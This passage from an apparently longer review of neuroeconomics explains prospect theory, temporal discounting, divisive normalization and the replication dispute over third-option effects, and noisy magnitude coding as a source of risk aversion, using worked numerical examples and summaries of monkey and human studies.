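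- **Problem 2.** Choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500.

In the first problem, 82% of people took the sure $2,400, and in the second, 83% took the chance of $2,500. If u($0) = 0, the first choice implies that u($2,400) > 0.33u($2,500) + 0.66u($2,400), which simplifies to 0.34u($2,400) > 0.33u($2,500). The second choice implies the reverse inequality, so no utility function fits both.

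Prospect theory replaces utility and probability with two other functions. The value function applies to gains and losses from a reference point, such as current wealth:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

When α and β are below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. When λ is above 1, losses weigh more than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. If α and β are 1 and λ is 2, a coin flip between winning and losing $100 has a value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50, so the person turns it down.

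The weighting function w(p) converts probabilities into decision weights. Many researchers use a formula by Drazen Prelec:

w(p) = exp(−δ(−ln p)^γ)

A gamble with a single prize is worth w(p)v(x). With δ = 1 and γ = 0.65, a 1% chance counts as about 7%, a 50% chance as 45% and a 99% chance as 95%. Plotted against p, w(p) forms an inverse S, the typical shape in experiments that tell people the probabilities.

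These weights explain the choices in both problems. In the first, the sure $2,400 carries 0.43 more weight than the 66% chance of $2,400, while the 33% chance of $2,500 carries a weight of only 0.34, so people prefer the sure money. In the second, the weights are nearly equal, at 0.35 on $2,400 and 0.34 on $2,500, so people prefer the larger prize.

Monkeys also violate the independence axiom. In Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz's *Risky choice* (2022), three rhesus monkeys made thousands of choices between gambles. They seldom reversed a preference outright, but their choice frequencies shifted in ways that expected utility theory does not allow. Prospect theory's probability weighting function explained the choices better. *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys* used the same design for both species and found similar weighting functions, though the humans had more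 concave utility functions and avoided risk more.

### Looking for the two functions in the brain

In a 2007 study that Wu and Glimcher describe, Sabrina Tom and her colleagues looked for loss aversion in brain scans. They offered people coin flips between a gain and a loss and varied the two amounts independently. In vmPFC and the ventral striatum, the BOLD signal rose with the possible gain and fell with the possible loss. If a signal rises by 0.1 units for each dollar of gain and falls by 0.2 for each dollar of loss, the neural estimate of the loss-aversion coefficient λ is 2. People with a larger gap between the two slopes were also more loss averse in their choices.

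Choices can show that losses weigh more than gains, but not whether gains and losses share a single signal or a separate system, perhaps one for fear, handles losses. These scans support a single signal. They could not test the reference point, because the analysis assumed that it was zero for everyone. Yang, Li and Stuphorn (2022), in *Primate anterior insular cortex represents economic decision variables proposed by prospect theory*, studied the reference point by having monkeys gamble for tokens that they could win or lose. The activity of neurons in the anterior insula varied with the number of tokens a monkey already had, and the value signals for the options were more sensitive to changes in losses than in gains.

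Evidence on probability weighting is less consistent. Hsu and colleagues (2009), in *Neural Response to Reward Anticipation under Risk Is Nonlinear in Probabilities*, found that activity in the human striatum did not rise linearly with the probability of winning. Other teams have reported a linear response there, or have found the distortion in the dorsolateral or medial prefrontal cortex instead. A nonlinear response is also hard to interpret, because the person may distort probabilities or the BOLD signal may be nonlinear in value. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing options of equal value, as in the experiment with pairs of juices.

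People's weighting functions also depend on how they learn the probabilities. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, people learned how often they could hit a target on a touchscreen within 0.7 seconds and then chose between gambles on their own accuracy. They tended to underweight small probabilities and overweight larger ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex correlated with the weights both in these gambles and in gambles with stated odds.

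Imaizumi, Tymula and colleagues (2022), in *A neuronal prospect theory model in the brain reward circuitry*, fitted the formulas to individual neurons. Two monkeys saw pie charts that each showed one of ten amounts of liquid and one of ten probabilities, which gave 100 different gambles. The researchers fitted four rules to about 64,000 choices: expected value, expected utility, and prospect theory with either γ alone or both γ and δ free. Prospect theory with both parameters free did best in each monkey on a score that penalises extra parameters. The weighting curve was not an inverse S, however. One monkey's curve gives a 10% chance a weight of 15% and a 50% chance a weight of 71%.

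The team then recorded 686 neurons in the striatum and OFC while the monkeys just looked at the gambles. Of these, 164 (24%) fired more as both amount and probability rose, or less as both rose. The researchers fitted each of these cells with

rate = b + g × w(p) × m^α

where m is the amount of liquid, b is the baseline rate and g is the strength of the response. Prospect theory with both parameters again fitted best in the dorsal striatum, the ventral striatum and central OFC, while no rule was clearly best in medial OFC.

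Most cells did not share their monkey's weighting function. The researchers sorted the responses into five groups. In the largest (48% of the responses), the average curve gives a 10% chance almost no weight and a 50% chance a weight of 61%. When the team combined the groups in a simulated network, the network's 40,000 choices produced concave utility and weighting curves like those of the monkeys. An animal's weighting function may therefore come from many cells with different weighting functions.

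The monkeys' choices had already favoured prospect theory over expected utility, so the neural fits agree with that result but do not rule out any other model. All four formulas multiply a function of amount by a function of probability, so the fits do not test this product against, say, a sum. Because the two-parameter curve is flexible, a cell whose firing rate levels off at high probabilities would appear to have a curved w(p) even if the monkey treated probabilities correctly. The study also covers only gains, because an experimenter cannot take back juice that a monkey has drunk.

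### One discount curve or two systems

People usually value money less the longer they must wait for it. Under exponential discounting, the simplest rule, value shrinks by the same proportion with each day of delay. Someone who follows this rule and takes $10 today over $11 tomorrow must also take $10 in a year over $11 in a year and a day. But many people who take the $10 today would wait the extra day for the $11 if both payments were about a year away.

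A hyperbolic discount function can explain this switch. The subjective value of an amount A after a delay of D days is

SV = A / (1 + kD)

where k measures impatience. If k is 0.12, $11 tomorrow is worth $9.82, so $10 today wins. After a year the $10 is worth about 22 cents and the $11 about 24 cents, so the $11 wins. Another rule, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, explains the switch differently. It multiplies every delayed reward by a factor β below 1 and by a second factor, δ, for each day of delay. If β is 0.9 and δ is almost 1, $11 tomorrow is worth $9.90 and loses to $10 today. A year from now both sums carry the factor β, which cancels out, so the $11 wins.

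McClure, Laibson and colleagues (2004), in *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards*, proposed that β and δ reflect two brain systems, one impatient and one patient. They scanned 14 people as they chose between smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones, at delays of up to six weeks. The ventral striatum, medial OFC, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex were more active when one option was money that day. Lateral prefrontal and parietal areas were active whatever the delay, and more active in difficult choices. When money was available that day but people chose to wait, these areas were more active than those that responded to immediate money. The team concluded that the two systems compete.

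Three years later, Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice*, reached the opposite conclusion about most of the same regions. Ten people in a scanner chose between $20 now and a larger sum, from $20.25 to $110, after a delay of six hours to 180 days. Kable and Glimcher fitted k to each person's choices. By these fits, $20 now was worth the same as $20.30 in a month to the most patient person and about $91 in a month to the most impulsive.

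The choices could not settle the dispute, because a sum of two exponential curves, one steep and one shallow, fitted them as well as the single hyperbola. The two accounts differ in what they predict about brain activity, since activity in a separate impatient system should fall with delay faster than the person's own valuation does. Kable and Glimcher instead found that activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex followed each person's own discount curve, falling gently with delay for patient people and steeply for impulsive ones. Each person's own discount rate, k, also explained the activity better than a single k for everyone.

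A single value signal could also explain the earlier result. If k is 0.01, $20 is worth $20 today but only about $15 in a month, so a region that tracks value will be more active when money is available today. But Kable and Glimcher offered an immediate $20 on every trial, so a fixed bonus for immediacy would have been constant and their analysis could not have detected it. Their result is evidence against an impatient system that discounts more steeply than the person does, but it does not rule out every special effect of immediate money.

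Of all these tests, the discounting test gained the most from neural data, because a hyperbola and a sum of two exponentials predict almost the same choices. The scans helped to decide between two mechanisms for nearly the same decision rule. A single value signal may still depend on several regions. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* used magnetic stimulation on this region at the side of the brain and concluded that the region helps people to wait by focusing them on future outcomes. The study also examined how the region interacts with the value signal in the striatum.

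### Why investors sell their winners

Investors tend to sell stocks that have risen and keep those that have fallen, a habit that economists call the disposition effect. Suppose someone paid $100 each for two stocks, and one now trades at $120 and the other at $80. Leaving taxes aside, the purchase prices should not matter, since they do not affect future prices. The investor may sell the winner because they expect prices to reverse. Another explanation is realization utility, the idea that people enjoy the act of selling at a gain and dislike selling at a loss.

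A mistaken belief that prices swing back would lead to the same sales, so sales alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, but brain activity might. If realization utility is right, the value signal in vmPFC should rise with the gain since purchase while an investor is deciding whether to sell, and this relationship should be stronger in people with a larger disposition effect. Activity in the ventral striatum, which responds to outcomes as well as offers, should also rise when investors sell at a gain.

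If investors sold winners because of their beliefs about future prices, there should be no such rise at the moment of sale, since selling at the market price makes them no richer. Scans that showed a rise would therefore count against this explanation, which the sales data don't rule out. Even then, the inference would depend on the rise reflecting utility rather than something else that accompanies selling a winner, such as relief at having locked in the gain.

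## How context changes value: divisive normalization and adaptation

Expected utility theory and hyperbolic discounting give each option a value that does not depend on the other options. Sensory systems often respond to a stimulus differently depending on what else is present. For example, a bright light makes the visual system's responses to two dimmer lights more alike, so it is harder to tell which of the two is brighter. Kenway Louie, Paul Glimcher and their colleagues argue that the brain adjusts values in a similar way, so that a good third option makes people worse at choosing between the best two.

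### A rule borrowed from vision

In divisive normalization, the brain divides a cell's response by the summed activity of its neighbours. Louie and Glimcher (2019), in *Normalization principles in computational neuroscience*, recount that researchers first proposed this computation for early visual cortex and later found it in many other regions and senses. Applied to choice, the response to option i is

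R_i = K × v_i / (σ + sum of all values on offer)

where v_i is the option's value, K scales the responses, and σ is a constant that sets how quickly they level off as values grow.

Let K be 100 and σ be 10, and take two options worth 10 and 8. The denominator is 28, so the responses are 35.7 and 28.6, a gap of about 7.1. A third option worth 6 raises the denominator to 34, which lowers the first two responses to 29.4 and 23.5 and shrinks the gap to 5.9. If the noise in each response stays the same size, the chooser confuses the best two options more often. With Gumbel noise of scale 5, as in the logit rule, the chooser takes the best option 4.2 times as often as the second best when only those two are on offer, and 3.2 times as often when the third is added.

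The logit rule would keep this ratio the same, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The example also violates regularity, a weaker property under which adding an option never raises another option's share. Adding the third option, which takes 7% of the choices, raises the second-best option's share from 19% to 22% and lowers the best option's share from 81% to 71%. Every random utility model whose values and noise do not depend on the menu satisfies regularity.

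Normalization divides all the responses by the same denominator, so it never changes their order. It makes choices less accurate, but cannot make a worse option the most likely choice.

### Where the brain normalizes value

Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011), in *Reward-value based gain control*, recorded from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where each neuron is active before eye movements to a particular place, its response field. A neuron's firing rose with the reward for looking into its response field and fell as the rewards for looking elsewhere grew. This happened in both the neuron's response to the targets and its baseline rate. Shen, Louie and Glimcher (2023), in *Flexible control of representational dynamics in a disinhibition-based model of decision-making*, fitted the normalization formula to these firing rates and accounted for 96% of the variation with two free parameters.

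LIP neurons also respond to attention and to the preparation of eye movements, and a large reward elsewhere would draw both away from the response field, so recordings from regions more closely tied to valuation are important. Their results are mixed. Yamada, Louie and colleagues (2018), in *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex*, found that neurons in monkeys' medial OFC followed the formula when the animals chose freely between lotteries, but the formula did poorly when only one of the two options could pay anything. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found that the responses of offer value cells in central OFC did not depend on the alternative. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* calls the evidence for divisive normalization in the brain's valuation regions scant and concludes that the formula poorly describes the values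 people learn in experiments. A reviewer of that study objected that its final test offered only two options at a time, whereas nearly all of the formula's testable predictions need three or more.

### The third snack

Louie, Khaw and Glimcher (2013), in *Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making*, tested the prediction about a third option in monkeys and humans. The people chose among three snacks whose values the researchers already knew. The researchers measured relative accuracy, the share of choices that went to the best snack when people picked one of the best two. In both species, relative accuracy fell as the value of the third option rose.

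Gluth, Kern and colleagues (2020), in *Value-based attention but not divisive normalization influences decisions with multiple alternatives*, repeated the human experiment with 102 participants, and then ran a version with 37 participants while tracking their eyes. They registered their plans in advance and consulted the original team. For each participant, they estimated how the choice between the best two snacks depended on the values of all three, measured on a standard scale:

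| Experiment | Participants | Effect of best snack | Effect of second best | Effect of third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct replication | 102 | 1.11 | −0.81 | −0.01 |
| Eye tracking | 37 | 1.10 | −0.92 | −0.02 |

Normalization implies a negative number in the last column, but neither estimate differed significantly from zero. The experiment was large enough to find such an effect, since this test detected it in 87% of the 1,000 replications the team simulated with people who did normalize. For the eye-tracking experiment, a separate Bayesian analysis gave a Bayes factor of 158 in favour of no effect, meaning the data were 158 times as likely if the third snack had no effect as under the alternative. This figure depends on how large an effect the alternative allows.

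Gluth and colleagues also found a flaw in one of the original tests, which divided the third snack's value by the average value of the best two. If the third snack is worth 1, a ratio of 0.8 means the best two are worth 2.5 together. Since each is worth more than 1, they differ by less than 0.5, and the choice between them is hard. A ratio of 0.4 means they are worth 5 together, so they can differ by almost 3. Because high ratios go with hard choices, accuracy falls as the ratio rises even without normalization. In simulations without normalization, comparing high with low ratios gave a false positive 27% of the time, while comparing high with low raw values did so about 2% of the time.

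People did take longer to choose when the third snack was more valuable. Early in a trial, they looked at good and bad third snacks about equally, but they lost interest in the bad ones sooner. Gluth and colleagues could explain this with a model in which valuable items attract people's gaze and people favour what they look at. Summerfield and Dumbalska (2020), in *How does value distract?*, call the replication a textbook example of good practice, but point out that attention does not explain the results from monkeys, which responded about ten times as fast as the humans yet showed a larger effect.

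Webb, Glimcher and Louie disputed the conclusion that year in their reply, *Divisive normalization does influence decisions with multiple alternatives*. Part of the disagreement was about how to fit the model. Normalization requires the other options to enter the denominator with a positive weight. If the fit forbids negative weights, noise alone can produce a positive average, because negative estimates are excluded. When the fit allowed either sign, very few participants in the eye-tracking experiment had a positive weight. As of November 2026, the replication atlas kept by FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, listed one replication of the 2013 study, the one by Gluth and colleagues, and recorded it as failed.

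### When a third option seems to help

In 2014 Bolton Chau and his colleagues reported the opposite effect. Twenty-one people in a scanner chose between two rectangles whose colour and orientation showed the size and probability of a reward. A third rectangle, the distractor, appeared beside them, but a signal marked it as unavailable a tenth of a second later. People had 1.6 seconds to choose, and they picked the better available rectangle more often when the distractor was valuable.

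Chau's team explained this with a network model in which each option excites its own group of neurons, and the groups compete through a shared pool of inhibitory cells. A more valuable distractor excites the pool more strongly. The extra inhibition may slow the decision, but it makes the outcome depend less on random fluctuations.

Gluth, Spektor and Rieskamp (2018), in *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making*, could not replicate this result either. In their experiments, valuable distractors slowed people down and made them try to choose the distractor, but had little effect on their choices between the other two options. They proposed that valuable things capture attention even when they are irrelevant.

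Chau, Law and colleagues (2020), in *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making*, then reanalysed both teams' data, including an experiment by Gluth's team with 44 participants. They found that a valuable distractor helped when the two available options were close in value, and that this benefit shrank or reversed when the choice was easy. They explain this with a model that has two routes, one using shared inhibition and one using normalization, where the first to finish makes the choice. In simulations of this model, the distractor's average effect was almost exactly zero because its helpful and harmful effects cancelled out. An average near zero, like the one in the snack experiments, is therefore compatible with both effects.

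But this model also makes the theory harder to refute, since it allows the distractor to help, harm or have no effect. Its distinctive prediction is that the effect changes with difficulty. Chau and colleagues tested this with a regression that measures the distractor's value relative to the best option, which is a weakness. For example, a distractor worth 3 has a relative value of −2 when the available options are worth 5 and 3, and −7 when they are worth 10 and 8. People usually find it easier to tell 5 from 3 than 10 from 8, so accuracy could rise with relative value even if everyone ignored the distractor.

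Some causal evidence also comes from stimulating the intraparietal sulcus, a fold in the human parietal cortex to which Chau and colleagues attribute normalization. *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* reports that this stimulation disrupted the harmful effect of distractors.

Shen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Early versus late noise differentially enhances or degrades context-dependent choice*, offer another way to reconcile the results. In their simulations, context improved accuracy when noise entered before normalization and reduced it when noise entered afterward. They then verified both predictions.

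Late noise, which enters after normalization, makes the options harder to tell apart because normalization shrinks the gap between the responses but not the noise. But if the noise enters earlier, the division shrinks it along with the values. Adding a third option can even help if the denominators are noisy and differ between options. An error of 2 is about 7% of a denominator of 28 but only 6% of a denominator of 34, so a larger sum makes the division more reliable. If this account is right, a test of normalization has to establish where the noise enters, which the earlier experiments did not set out to do.

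### Mistakes as a way to save effort

Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016), in *Rational Imprecision*, worked out what normalization implies for choice in general. They published the axioms in 2019 as *Choice-theoretic foundations of the divisive normalization model*. In their version, each option has a fixed value v(x), and each menu A has a positive number F(A) that divides all the values on it. With Gumbel noise, the probability of choosing x is

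P(x from A) = e^(v(x)/F(A)) / (sum of e^(v(y)/F(A)) over every option y in A)

This is the logit rule with a noise level that depends on the menu. With noise of scale 5, F in the earlier example is 1.4 for the two-option menu and 1.7 for the three-option menu.

The same probabilities solve a different problem, in which choosing accurately takes effort. Entropy measures how random a choice is. For two options it is 0 when the chooser always takes the same one, and it reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when each is equally likely. Suppose the chooser incurs an effort penalty of F(A) for each unit by which entropy falls below its maximum, and picks the probabilities that maximise average value minus this penalty. On the menu with values 10 and 8, F(A) is 1.4. Choosing at random gives an average value of 9 with no penalty. Always taking the better option gives 10 minus a penalty of 1.4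 × 0.69, or 9.03. Taking it 81% of the time, as normalization predicts, gives 9.61 minus 0.28, or 9.33, which is the maximum.

A third description refers only to choices. Steverson and colleagues relax independence of irrelevant alternatives, so that ratios between choice shares need to be equal across menus only after each menu's ratios are transformed by a function specific to that menu. The functions must also meet a technical condition. In the example, the ratios are 4.17 and 3.24, and raising the first to the power 1.4 and the second to the power 1.7 gives 7.4 both times. They prove that any pattern of choice probabilities that fits one of the three descriptions also fits the other two.

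Choices alone therefore can't show whether a brain normalizes values or weighs accuracy against effort. They also provide little evidence about the formula used to explain the LIP recordings, because F(A) can be any positive number for each menu, and the sum of the values plus σ is only one possibility. Steverson and colleagues point out that their model allows violations of strong stochastic transitivity. Under this principle, people who usually choose X over Y and Y over Z choose X over Z at least as reliably as they make either of those choices. People often violate it. If F(A) is proportional to σ plus the sum of the values, the model always satisfies the principle when two options are on offer. The model can fit the violations because F(A) can take other forms.

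### Is normalization efficient?

Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, uses this equivalence to argue that many inconsistent choices reflect a good compromise between precision and energy use. Precise neural signals take energy, and beyond some point more precision is not worth the extra energy. He argues that divisive normalization comes close to conveying the most information about value possible per spike, and that people's inconsistencies are its by-products.

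This argument depends on a realistic account of how much energy precision takes. Steverson and colleagues base theirs on the physical principle that reducing entropy always takes energy. The physical minimum, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at body temperature, is billions of times less than the energy a single spike uses, and far too small to explain the mistakes people make. The energy the brain actually uses may be large enough, but the theorem does not require it to be proportional to entropy.

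Whether a code is efficient also depends on which values the chooser tends to encounter. Bucher and Brandenburger showed in 2022 that *Divisive normalization is an efficient code for multivariate Pareto-distributed environments*, in which small values are common and a few are very large. Real environments may not follow this distribution. In a 2023 experiment, Kurtz-David and colleagues put people in different environments and reported that *Choosers Adapt Value Coding to the Environment, But Do Not Attain Efficiency*.

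### Range adaptation and its correction

Cells in the orbitofrontal cortex adapt to context differently, by adjusting to the range of values on offer. An offer value cell's firing rises linearly with the value of one juice. When the range of that juice's values doubles, the slope halves, so the cell always uses its full range of firing rates. Each group of cells adapts to the range of its own juice, whereas in divisive normalization all the options share one denominator.

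Range adaptation creates a problem for any circuit that chooses by comparing firing rates. Suppose the cells can fire at up to 20 spikes per second above baseline, and offers range from 0 to 2 drops of juice A and 0 to 5 drops of juice B. One drop of A adds 10 spikes per second and one drop of B adds 4, so one drop of A is worth 2.5 drops of B. If the experimenter now offers up to 10 drops of B, each drop adds only 2 spikes per second and one drop of A is worth 5 drops of B, so an experimenter could produce any preference between the juices by changing the ranges.

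Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, tested whether adaptation to the range of values shifts monkeys' preferences. In each of 220 sessions, they halved or doubled the range of one juice between two blocks of trials and measured the relative value of the juices in each block. If adaptation were uncorrected, the two measurements would differ by a factor of 2. The average ratio between them was 1.006, statistically indistinguishable from 1, so changing the range did not detectably shift the monkeys' preferences.

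Rustichini and colleagues conclude that the decision circuit corrects for the adaptation. They suggest that it rescales the strength of the connections from the offer value cells, so that when the range of B doubles, each spike from the B cells counts twice as much. This would restore the original exchange rate, but they did not observe the correction itself. We would also expect stable preferences if the monkeys' choices did not depend on these cells.

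Adaptation makes choices near the indifference point more consistent, even though the circuit corrects for it to keep that point where it was. When no offer exceeds 2 drops, a cell whose firing rate is spread over 10 drops uses only 4 of its 20 spikes per second, whereas an adapted cell uses all 20, so noise in its firing causes fewer mistakes. Assuming linear responses, Rustichini and colleagues proved that adapting fully to the range, with the correction in place, maximises the average value of what the animal chooses. As their theory predicts, the average payoff in their experiments was lower when the range of values was wider.

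The straight lines are not optimal, because an efficient sensory cell would devote most of its firing range to the values that occur most often. In one session, 68% of the offers of juice A were a single drop, so such a cell's response should have risen steeply up to one drop and then flattened. But across 447 responses, the curves bent one way about as often as the other and were close to straight on average. Rustichini and colleagues calculate that the benefit of adapting to the range outweighs the loss from keeping the lines straight, and suggest that straight lines may make transitive choices easier.

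## How imprecise coding of magnitudes produces risk aversion

Normalization and range adaptation concern how firing rates relate to values, but errors can also arise earlier, when a person perceives the amounts on offer. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) argue in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* that these errors make people avoid risk even if they care only about their average winnings.

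Expected utility theory explains risk aversion by the falling marginal utility of wealth, but marginal utility barely changes over small sums. Suppose someone with $50,000 and a logarithmic utility function can choose between a sure $10 and a 58% chance of a larger prize. A risk-neutral chooser, who considers only the average payoff, is indifferent when the prize is $17.24. The person with logarithmic utility needs about a tenth of a cent more, whereas people in experiments often need several dollars more. In 2000 Matthew Rabin pointed out that a utility function curved enough to explain such caution would also make people refuse extremely favourable bets at larger stakes.

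### From noisy numbers to cautious choices

The model draws on research into how people judge the number of dots they see without counting them. People tell 20 dots from 25 about as reliably as 40 from 50, so their accuracy depends on the ratio between the numbers. This fits a logarithmic scale, on which equal ratios are equal distances apart. There are signs that people use the same scale for written numbers. When they estimate the prices of products, for instance, their estimates spread out in proportion to the price. Khaw and colleagues suggest that people often judge a gamble by an approximate sense of size instead of doing the arithmetic. They do not suppose that people misread "$20" or would ever take a sure $20 over a sure $22.

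Let X be the prize, p the chance of winning it and C the sure amount. The model has four steps:

1. **Encode.** The prize produces an internal signal r_X, equal to log X plus random noise with standard deviation ν. The sure amount produces a signal r_C in the same way.
2. **Expect.** The chooser has a prior, a belief about which amounts are likely to come up. The logarithms of these amounts follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
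3. **Estimate.** The chooser combines each signal with the prior by Bayes' rule. The best estimate of log X is (1 − β)μ + βr_X, where β = σ²/(σ² + ν²).
4. **Choose.** The chooser takes the gamble if p times the estimated prize exceeds the estimated sure amount.

The factor β is below 1 whenever there is noise, so every estimate shrinks towards the middle of the prior. Suppose σ is 0.4 and ν is 0.2, so that β is 0.8, and the prior is centred on $20. A signal that exactly matches $40 then leads to an estimate of about $34.80, and one that matches $10 leads to about $11.50. The larger amount is 4 times the smaller one, but its estimate is only about 3 times as large. Shrinking is still the best policy for someone with noisy signals, because an unusually high signal probably overstates the true amount.

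In logarithms, the condition in step 4 becomes log p + βr_X > βr_C, or r_X − r_C > log(1/p)/β. The difference between the two signals varies around log(X/C) with a standard deviation of √2 × ν, so

P(gamble) = Φ( [log(X/C) − log(1/p)/β] / (√2 × ν) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The person takes the gamble half the time when log(X/C) = log(1/p)/β. With p = 0.58 and β = 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.545/0.8 = 0.681, so the prize must be about 1.98 times the sure amount, against 1.72 for a risk-neutral chooser. To match a sure $10, it must be $19.76. The chooser values every dollar equally but underestimates how much larger the prize is.

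Noise also makes choices random, and in this model ν controls both risk aversion and randomness. Doubling ν to 0.4 lowers β to 0.5, raises the required prize to 2.97 times the sure amount, and makes choices depend less on the amounts. In a random utility model with a curved utility function, separate parameters control risk aversion and randomness.

The bias reverses for losses. A 50% chance of losing $20 costs $10 on average, but if β is 0.8, a $20 loss seems less than twice as large as a $10 loss, so the gamble seems better than losing $10 for sure. The model therefore predicts that people avoid risk for gains and seek it for losses, as Kahneman and Tversky found.

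### Testing the model on choices

Khaw and colleagues asked 20 Columbia students to choose between a sure amount, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58% chance of a prize one to four times as large. They used awkward numbers to discourage mental arithmetic and repeated each problem several times in random order. As the formula predicts, choices depended mainly on X/C, the ratio of the prize to the sure amount. The choice curves for the different sure amounts nearly coincided, although the curve for $31.40 was somewhat flatter.

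The team compared this model with a random utility model in which the utility of a gain x is a power function, x^a. With separate parameters for each student, the data favoured noisy coding by a Bayes factor above 10²⁶. This result does not rule out curved utility, because a power function with a = 0.8 makes the person indifferent at exactly the same ratio, 1.98. The models differ in where the noise enters. If noise of a fixed size is added to utility, choices should become more consistent as the stakes rise, because the gaps in utility grow. The students' choices did not follow this pattern. But if the noise were added to the logarithm of utility, the two models would predict identical choice probabilities.

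Better evidence is that students whose choices were more random also tended to be more risk averse, as the model predicts if people differ mainly in ν. But both measures came from the same choices, so errors in estimating one could affect the other. Several experiments have also found that people avoid risk more while they hold a list of letters or digits in memory, which should make their coding noisier. In another experiment, such a task made choices more random but did not significantly increase risk aversion. Khaw and colleagues object that this experiment measured risk aversion with a model that fits their own data poorly.

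### Fitting the code to the environment

The basic model treats ν as fixed, but under efficient coding it should depend on the amounts people expect. Khaw and colleagues derive this from a limit on capacity. Suppose the internal signal has noise of standard deviation ω, and its average level can vary across amounts with a standard deviation of at most Ω. A chooser who stretches the logarithmic scale to fill this range has ν = (ω/Ω)σ. With ω/Ω = 0.5, narrowing the prior from σ = 0.4 to 0.2 lowers ν from 0.2 to 0.1. Choices should then respond more sharply to the amounts, while β, and therefore the indifference point, stays the same.

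Frydman and Jin (2020), in *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice*, tested whether people are more sensitive to payoffs when the payoffs vary over a narrower range. People chose between gambles and sure amounts in two conditions, one with a wide range of payoffs and one with a narrow range. Thirty of the choices were the same in both. On these shared trials, an extra dollar in the sure amount was associated with an 18.6% increase in the probability of choosing it in the narrow condition and a 13.7% increase in the wide one. People also chose faster in the narrow condition, so their greater sensitivity did not come from taking more time.

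The participants then judged whether two-digit numbers were above or below a reference number. They were faster and more accurate with numbers they had seen more often. Their estimated noise in this task had a rank correlation of 0.30 with their noise in the risky choices. This task involved no risk, so attitudes to risk cannot explain the correlation, although general attentiveness could.

In a second experiment, Frydman and Jin kept the range of payoffs fixed and changed how often each payoff came up. People gambled more when large payoffs were common than when small ones were. If people code common payoffs more precisely, those who often see large payoffs should distinguish them well, and the perceived prize will shrink less. Efficient coding can therefore produce risk seeking as well as risk aversion, depending on the environment.

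Goods without a price raise a further problem, because the experimenter doesn't know their true value. Polanía, Woodford and Ruff (2019), in *Efficient coding of subjective value*, estimated these values from repeated ratings. In their first experiment, 38 people rated 64 supermarket foods, rated them again in a surprise second round, and then chose between pairs. People chose less consistently between foods whose ratings had varied more between rounds, even after the researchers accounted for the difference in average rating. A second experiment with 37 people and a numbered scale gave the same result.

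The researchers then inferred each person's prior and the value of each food from the ratings alone, and used them to predict the choices, adjusting only the amount of noise. Their efficient coding model predicted the choices better than the alternatives they tested. The inferred priors put more probability on liked foods, so the model predicts more consistent choices among liked foods than among disliked ones. A logarithmic code would instead make people worse at telling high values apart than low ones.

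In the model of Polanía and colleagues, estimates shift away from the most common values, whereas in the model of Khaw and colleagues they shrink towards the middle of the prior. The direction differs because Polanía and colleagues assume that, across the whole scale, more common values are coded more precisely. A signal near a common value then fits a wider range of values on the rarer side, which pulls the estimate in that direction. Efficient coding therefore does not by itself imply risk aversion, because the predicted bias depends on the shapes of both the code and the prior.

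### Number coding in the parietal cortex

Neurons in the intraparietal sulcus respond to numbers, and different patches respond most strongly to different numbers. *Individual risk attitudes arise from noise in neurocognitive magnitude representations* (2023) uses this tuning to measure the noise directly. In a scanner, people judged which of two clouds of coins contained more. The researchers fitted a preferred number to each patch of parietal cortex, then used the model in reverse to estimate from the pattern of activity which number a person had seen. The wider the range of numbers compatible with the pattern, the noisier the person's coding.

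In a separate task, the same people chose between sure sums and gambles. Those with more precise parietal coding chose more consistently and were less risk averse, though the connection was modest. In a preliminary version of the analysis, with 64 people, the correlation between neural precision and risk attitude was 0.26 when payoffs appeared as clouds of coins and 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero, when they appeared as numerals. Precision in the coin judgements predicted risk attitudes somewhat better, with correlations of 0.35 for coin payoffs and 0.28 for numerals.

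Differences between people could have many causes, such as education or general ability, so it helps to study changes within one person. In *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference on parietal magnitude representations*, de Hollander, Grueschow and colleagues (2026) had 30 people choose between a sure payment of 5 to 28 Swiss francs and a 55% chance of a larger one. The two amounts appeared one after the other as clouds of coins, so people had to hold the first in memory. If memory adds noise, estimates of the first amount should be drawn further towards the prior. A large prize should therefore look less attractive when it comes first, and a small prize more attractive.

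The researchers converted each indifference point into a risk-neutral probability, the chance of winning at which a risk-neutral person would have the same indifference point. For someone who needs a prize 1.98 times the sure amount, this is 1/1.98, or 51%. When the gamble came first, the risk-neutral probability averaged 58.0% at the lowest stakes and 37.3% at the highest, compared with a true chance of 55%. The average at the lowest stakes suggests risk seeking, but this is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from 48.2% to 67.3%. The order of the options had a clear effect at every level of stakes, which a fixed utility function cannot produce because order changes neither the amounts nor the odds.

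The results were less clear in a version with numerals and 58 participants. Participants were more risk averse when the gamble came first, especially at high stakes, but only 10 had clearly noisier coding of the first option. Another 5 had clearly noisier coding of the second, which memory noise does not explain.

De Hollander and colleagues also decoded the first amount from parietal activity on each trial, though only crudely, as decoded and actual amounts had a correlation of about 0.17. On trials with more decoded uncertainty, people chose more randomly, and their risk-neutral probabilities were an average of 18.5 percentage points from the true 55%, compared with 16.7 points on the other trials. This gap is small and may be partly an artefact. The measure ignores the direction of the bias, and more random choices make an indifference point harder to locate, which tends to increase its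 apparent distance from 55%. A lapse of attention could also make both the parietal signal and the choice noisier without one causing the other.

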